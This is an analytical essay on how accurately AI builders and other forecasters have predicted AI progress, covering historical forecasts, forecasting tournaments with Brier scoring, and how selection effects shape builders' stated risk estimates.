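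Nobody understood such programs better than they did, and Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". Their predictions seem to have failed because they assumed that the next steps would be as easy as the first. Knowledge of chess turned out to be more useful for judging the chess prediction than knowledge of the programs. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read the articles behind that prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

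Simon's most famous prediction, made in 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that the rest of the passage, which hardly anyone quotes, is much less extreme. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that takes flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. That was a good forecast for 1980 and still describes 2026 fairly well.

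### What Minsky said

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a cofounder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Writers still cite this quote as the standard example of a builder's overconfidence, but Minsky denied saying it.

There are good reasons to believe the denial. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot, could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky later recalled agreeing with another pioneer, John McCarthy, that AI would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser couldn't find either man saying anything like that before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered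 their early views as more cautious than they were.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that period ended in 1997, when the best machines could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but couldn't hold a conversation. Minsky was too optimistic by decades, though fewer people would dismiss his prediction now.

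Minsky judged the field better in 1984, when companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that these systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. At a conference panel that year, senior AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that excessive expectations would end in disaster. The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later.

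### Critics who didn't build AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that people recognize what matters in a situation without following explicit rules, so programs made of rules would stall after their early successes. Most AI researchers ignored or misrepresented the report. Muehlhauser expected to find it weak, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely right about 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons.

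Dreyfus was less reliable about what computers could never do. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Read literally, such claims now look wrong, because today's neural networks run on digital computers. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to an MIT program. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965.

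The British mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict in 1973, in a review for the body that funded British science. He blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn, a program that looks six moves ahead must consider 729 million sequences (30⁶). He thought programs coped with this problem only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Lighthill was right that general intelligence was far off, but he was wrong that people had to supply the knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat the strongest conventional program.

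Some builders had been as cautious as these critics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze. In 1961 he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might take a new type of computer, in which no single component does anything easy to describe. That description fits neural networks well. But in 1963 he correctly predicted that research on artificial neurons would produce nothing spectacular for another decade or two.

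At the same 1961 event, John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who later criticized machine translation, listed things computers did badly. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static, and Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent less than 15 hours studying the subject in those years, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, could easily have believed them, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after 40 hours.

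### Why the famous predictions mislead

People tend to quote striking predictions, and a bold prediction that failed is more striking than a cautious one that came true. Suppose ten out of a hundred researchers make bold predictions, and a bold prediction is ten times as likely to be repeated as a cautious one. More than half of the repeated predictions will then come from those ten.

A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture of what builders thought. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI were asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

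| Answer in 1972 | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

Few people would say that human-level AI existed by 2022, fifty years after 1972. So well over half of the respondents were too optimistic, but the largest group was right. Only about a quarter were as optimistic as the famous quotations suggest.

Cautious builders also tend not to publish dates. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts and found only three from 1971 to 1992, when the field was wary of big promises. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that people often stated long-range forecasts too vaguely to check, so many of the published predictions can't be used to judge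 how well anyone predicted.

### The 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. A collection that large should be better evidence than a few quotations. Brooks cited the study in 2014 for its finding that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's.

The finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet has no column for who is an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, which marks the predictions that relied on expert authority alone. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Brooks himself appears on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that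 they made the error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because people who think it is centuries away choose other work. But the table can't show which group is most accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

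Other findings of the 2012 study don't depend on the error. Predictions made at around the same time often differed by 50 years, so most of them must be wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to seem important, though the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

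The 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined are less independent than they seem, because 46 of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the forecasts.

### Hinton, LeCun and Legg

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and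 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton knew as much as anyone about computer image recognition, and programs did become good at reading scans, but he was much less familiar with radiologists' daily work. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would free up 18% of the working day, which growing demand for scans could easily fill. A hospital that had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have run out of new ones in about 2021, because training takes about five years after medical school.

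Yann LeCun, by contrast, underestimated language models. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object that sits on a table and moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun had chosen the example himself to show what such models could never learn, though he can still argue that describing a moving table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to push one. Planned Obsolescence reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

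Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind, may turn out to have made the best long-range forecast of any builder. When Kruel asked in 2011 when machines would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. He uses that term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking most people can.

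It is too early to call this a success. Legg is now judging a different standard from the one in Kruel's question, and a late arrival would not have refuted his forecast of an even chance by 2028. Kruel also interviewed many people, so one of them was likely to land near the right date. More impressively, Legg has kept the same date as it has gone from 17 years away to about one. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 had postponed the machine he had in mind to about 1994.

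Legg has said that the forecast began with the growth of computing power, which anyone could have looked up. This approach fits the findings of Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh, who studied five famous AI predictions, including Dreyfus's. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

Other builders staked their careers on their expectations. About ten years ago, people such as Chris Olah, who later cofounded Anthropic, devoted themselves to AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits to having thought this was a bad bet. They were right, but Matthews is looking at people who became prominent because they were right.

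### Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks provides a much better test because he wrote down a long list of predictions with explicit dates. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he complained that pundits could make wild claims about AI without taking responsibility for being wrong. His own predictions covered self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he promised to review them every January until 2050.

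The table shows some of the results, mostly from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| What has to happen | Date given in 2018 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis run in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the leading company, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
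| Driverless taxis pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something similar in San Francisco |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A laboratory robot can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Nobody has demonstrated one |
| A laboratory robot can carry a package from a van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | Nobody has plausibly demonstrated one |
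| AI has a new "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

This record is less impressive than it looks, because "not before" predictions come true if nothing happens. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars also gives a date by which something must happen. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

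The other predictions were still informative in 2018, because people with far more inside information were promising the opposite. Brooks reproduces a 2017 list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. The executives could see their companies' test data, while Brooks had spent four decades watching robots take much longer than expected. His experience was a better guide on this question than their access, though their interest in selling cars may also have influenced their predictions.

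His judgment of his taxi prediction for 2032 is less convincing. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years early. He doesn't count the prediction as wrong, because people at Waymo advise stuck cars remotely and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. That is a reasonable reading of "driverless", but in July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers toward the 50-city prediction, which he expected to win anyway. By that standard, the 2032 prediction has very probably failed.

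Brooks is sometimes hard on himself too. He expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025, and he marks that prediction as too optimistic because language models lack a proper memory of past events. Some chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so another grader might have given him at least partial credit.

His prediction of a "next big thing" is the most relevant to where AI is heading. He correctly said that researchers would already have published papers on it, and Google's transformer paper had appeared six months before his prediction. But he admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" and that he was lucky with the date. Language models are also a form of deep learning, so they don't fit well with a prediction about what would come after it. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) reported his January 2024 warning that another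 AI winter might be "just around the corner", but none has come in the almost three years since.

Brooks's predictions have been most accurate on subjects he knows from building robots. A company he cofounded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he was right that clutter and stairs would remain too difficult for other robots for years. If anything, he was too hopeful, expecting more progress on robots that help elderly people. He also knew not to make predictions on some subjects. He nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided he had no basis for a forecast.

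### Abilities and adoption

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a finished product, even software, typically needs another 20 years or more to spread. He adds that technologies that reshaped the world economy took over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. He thinks people go wrong when they see progress at one stage and expect the others to move as quickly.

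The cases support Brooks on adoption, since Hinton and the car executives all expected machines to replace people much sooner than they did. Builders have misjudged AI's abilities in both directions. Simon, Newell and Minsky expected too much too soon, while LeCun and most language researchers expected too little from the models of the 2020s. Brooks's record therefore justifies trusting him about when robots will be common in homes, but not about what the next language model will be able to do.

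Armstrong and Sotala offer a plausible reason for the difference. They argue that some progress takes a lot of ordinary work, which people can estimate from similar projects, while other progress needs a new insight. Putting taxis in another city is mostly ordinary work, such as mapping streets and getting permits. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved, because insight is hard to foresee.

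But adoption is sometimes fast. Brooks says he failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release, according to OpenAI. Brooks could reply that chatting with a model is very different from rebuilding a business around one. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten adoption cycles, he answered that people always think "this time is different". That belief is common and has usually been wrong. But in all of his historical examples, people had to spread the technology themselves, and AI may do some of that work.

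Slow adoption helps protect against some dangers, such as sudden mass unemployment, because employers must first buy AI systems and reorganize around them. It offers much less protection against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes control inside the laboratory that trained it. Those dangers depend mainly on what a single system can do, and both optimistic and skeptical builders have repeatedly been wrong about what systems would be able to do.

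## How do builders score against other forecasters?

Asking builders and other people the same questions in advance and scoring their answers later is a fairer test than comparing famous predictions, because people remember the striking ones. Several groups have collected AI forecasts this way, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

### How to mark a probability

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance isn't simply right or wrong when it happens. A common way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score:

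*Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they give the probability they believe. Suppose you correctly believe an event has a 30% chance. Your score will average 0.21 if you say 30%, and 0.25 if you say 10% to sound more certain.

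In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Domain experts in a 2022 tournament had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Score if it hadn't happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
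| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both groups did badly, the experts slightly less so. But a single surprise strongly affects such comparisons. The experts gained 0.119 on the superforecasters because the event happened, and would have lost only 0.007 if it hadn't. The superforecasters would need about 17 similar questions on which nothing happened to catch up, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

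### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

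By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
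| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as one event that happened, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. This is the tournament's best evidence that knowing about AI helps people forecast it.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

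The AI experts' lead on AI questions may have come partly from optimism about technology and not from anything they had learned by working on AI. On the climate questions, climate experts and superforecasters both expected clean technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the machines captured 10,000. Perhaps specialists expect more progress in their own subjects than generalists do, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

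Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Someone who has a good trend line and many forecasts may therefore gain little from finding the best expert.

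### How many of the experts were builders?

Very few of the tournament's experts could have been AI builders. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) counts nine AI experts who gave a date for advanced AI and five who estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A follow-up survey reached 23 AI experts, some of whom may not have been builders.

Medians from so few experts are unreliable. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. In the follow-up survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%. The tournament offered rewards and the survey didn't, but a fivefold difference suggests that the median depends heavily on which experts happen to answer. The 8.6% for the olympiad probably also came from a small group, so its lead over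 2.3% is weak evidence about builders in general.

Another contest had the opposite result. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. The forecasters underestimated the progress, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated it even more. Neither AI experts nor superforecasters were better at predicting benchmarks in both contests.

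### The milestones from 2016

AI Impacts' surveys include many more builders. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Scott Alexander scored their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

The researchers did well. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers' median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. The only one outside their 90% confidence interval was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do. They had even named 2023 as the year AI would write a good high school history essay.

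AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, and their answers were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median dates and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
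| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would take years to reach some milestones it had already reached, though they may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. But ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do a task and how soon it did.

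Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out forecast choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If "about six years" sounds right for a fairly hard problem, researchers will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The dates did slip in this way, with the median milestone moving three years later over the six years between the surveys. If he is right, the 2016 respondents succeeded partly because a reasonable-sounding delay happened to match the speed of progress.

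The final row of the table, a milestone reached after Alexander's article, also makes the 2016 survey look worse. If the unit distance result counts, AI reached that milestone 40 years before the 2016 median forecast and 11 years before the 2022 one. The 2016 researchers expected mathematical proof to take the longest of all 32 tasks.

The milestones are a good test of whether builders can predict the timing of progress in their own field, and builders succeeded once and then failed. The milestones can't show whether builders predict it better than other people, because AI Impacts didn't ask anyone else.

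### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analyzed the 421 replies. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents were also unusually worried. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

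| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
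| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and badly wrong only on Cybench. Some had thought companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on a hacking test. The starting levels include OpenAI's o3 results, though some people seem to have worked from the lower figures the organizers showed at first.

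The error on revenue was much larger, and the organizers' outdated starting figure explains only part of it. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so tripling would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Hinton and the car executives had expected faster adoption than occurred, whereas these forecasters, who were more excited about AI than almost anyone, underestimated it. Knowing which way technologists usually err about adoption therefore wouldn't have helped here.

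The survey also included questions related to catastrophe. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, so their Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. They did better on cybersecurity (60%, a score of 0.16) and on models' ability to act autonomously (65%, 0.12), where OpenAI also raised its ratings. OpenAI decides the ratings itself, so respondents had to predict the company's judgment as well as its models' abilities.

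People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict events and build a track record, made a different mix of errors. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 of their forecasts about AI. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also scored worse than Metaculus users usually do on other subjects, despite prize money, which may mean that AI is hard for anyone to forecast.

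### LEAP's forecasts so far

The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing panel, made more recent forecasts. Its computer scientists and economists made much the same forecasts, so the panel's overall record is roughly that of its computer scientists.

| Question | Experts' median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 by September 2026 |
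| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | Just over three hours in May 2026 |

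FrontierMath's problems come in four tiers of difficulty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked only about the first three, so the Tier 4 score that QbitAI reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle whether the experts were right. But a model that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems should score well above the experts' forecast of 75% on the easier ones. Their forecast was very probably four years too slow, though still closer than the public's forecast of 50%.

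The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the figure experts had forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

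The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If the November proof meets LEAP's criteria, the experts' Brier scores are 0.81 for their 2027 forecast, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

Panelists disagreed about what would count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many of those who gave low probabilities relied on the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and payment. They thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If LEAP requires the prize itself, the question can't resolve before late 2028, and the 10% forecast for 2027 will turn out to be good for a reason unrelated to AI. One panelist noted that AI must contribute something people probably couldn't have produced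 without it. That condition should be easier to meet, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

Criteria also differ on Metaculus. About 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance on isinlor's 2020 question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

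The Riemann proof doesn't help to compare builders with other people, because experts of every type, superforecasters and the public had all given similar probabilities. It does help to compare individual experts, since a quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter had given 10% or less. Many of the more confident experts, who did better on this question, cited Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a different one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. Some of the doubters dismissed such statements from companies, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the seven problems.

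The eight-hour forecast uses METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or four to six months at the two rates METR estimated in January for the 50% horizon. That points to autumn 2026, not the experts' 2030. The 80% horizon may grow more slowly, but 2030 looks late. Superforecasters had said 2028, so they will probably turn out closer than the experts on this question, the reverse of what happened in the 2022 tournament.

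All these comparisons are biased toward making forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast for 2030 can already be proved too slow in 2026 but can't be proved too fast until 2030. For example, LEAP's experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, which could still turn out to be far too optimistic. But progress in mathematics has been so far ahead of the forecasts that later results can't make them accurate.

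### Why scores can't yet identify who is right about catastrophe

People who know AI may be somewhat better than good generalists at predicting what it will be able to do in the next few years, but the evidence so far comes from small groups, and results conflict from one contest to another. Like other forecasters, builders have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. None of the contests compared a large group of people who train models with an equally large group of skilled outsiders.

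In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI. The most accurate forecasters didn't lean one way on catastrophe, so their scores give no reason to favor a high or low estimate of extinction risk.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. If worried and unworried people expect the same things by 2025, events up to then can't show which group is right about 2100. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the outcome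 will embarrass them.

Because the organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but a group can predict its members' opinions perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

Some questions about AGI have a similar weakness because they resolve on what people say. The tournament's AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but on a philosopher's judgment about capability, not on whether AI is dangerous. LEAP also asked what share of its panel will say in 2030 that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which is a guess about how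 other panelists will vote, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results, after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

Even waiting until 2100 might reveal little about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% chance by then, like the typical AI researcher, and another gives it 25%, like the typical safety leader. If no catastrophe happens, the first gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.0625. But the first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 75%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.27. Someone who initially trusted both equally should end up just 56% confident in the first. A catastrophe would favor the second forecaster by five to one, though it might leave no one alive to compare the forecasts.

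## Who becomes a builder, and how does that shape what builders say?

Forecasting scores can't yet show who is right about catastrophe, so people often fall back on what builders as a group believe. But a group's average belief depends on who joins, stays and speaks, as well as what its members have learned.

Suppose 1,000 capable people could go into AI. Half put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%, so their average estimate is 11%. Only 10% of the worried half become builders, compared with 30% of the calmer half, because many of the worried people don't want to help build something they think is dangerous. That makes 50 worried builders and 150 calmer ones, with an average estimate of 6.5%. Builders therefore see much less risk on average than everyone else, even though they learned nothing about the risk from building AI.

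If worried people are keener to enter, perhaps because they want to make AI safer, the bias runs the other way.

| Who becomes a builder | Builders' average | Average of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the worried, 30% of the calm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| 20% of each | 11% | 11% |
| 30% of the worried, 10% of the calm | 15.5% | 9.9% |

A pollster who knew the entry rates could correct the bias, but nobody knows the real rates. With the rates in the top row, each worried builder would represent ten people and each calm one 3.3, which would bring the average back to 11%.

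Selection can also hide things that builders have learned. Suppose that building AI leads everyone in the top row to raise their estimate by 70%, so that 20% becomes 34% and 2% becomes 3.4%. Builders would then average about 11%, and a survey would show no difference between them and the original 1,000. The computer scientists on the LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts as its economists. That could mean neither selection nor experience matters much, or that both matter and cancel out.

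Several filters like this affect builders, and they don't all push the same way.

| Filter | Effect on the risk that builders report |
|---|---|
| People who think AI is dangerous avoid building it | Lower |
| People who expect powerful AI soon choose to work on it | Unclear, but their timelines are shorter |
| Worried people start or join labs to make AI safer | Higher |
| Worried staff leave | Lower at the lab they leave |
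| Pay, shares and pride in the work reward comfortable beliefs | Mostly lower |
| Confidentiality and fear of dismissal discourage criticism | Lower |
| Talk of powerful, dangerous AI attracts investors and favorable rules | Higher |

### Who goes in

In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes how the field came to be full of people who didn't worry about extinction. Before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime, and he assumed researchers had good reasons to be calm. After ten years in the field, he decided their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower goals such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant. A student who wanted to think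 about superintelligence would presumably have found that field unwelcoming.

Some frontier labs began very differently. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that departing OpenAI safety staff started Anthropic. A company with those founders is unlikely to have hired people as calm as those Krueger describes.

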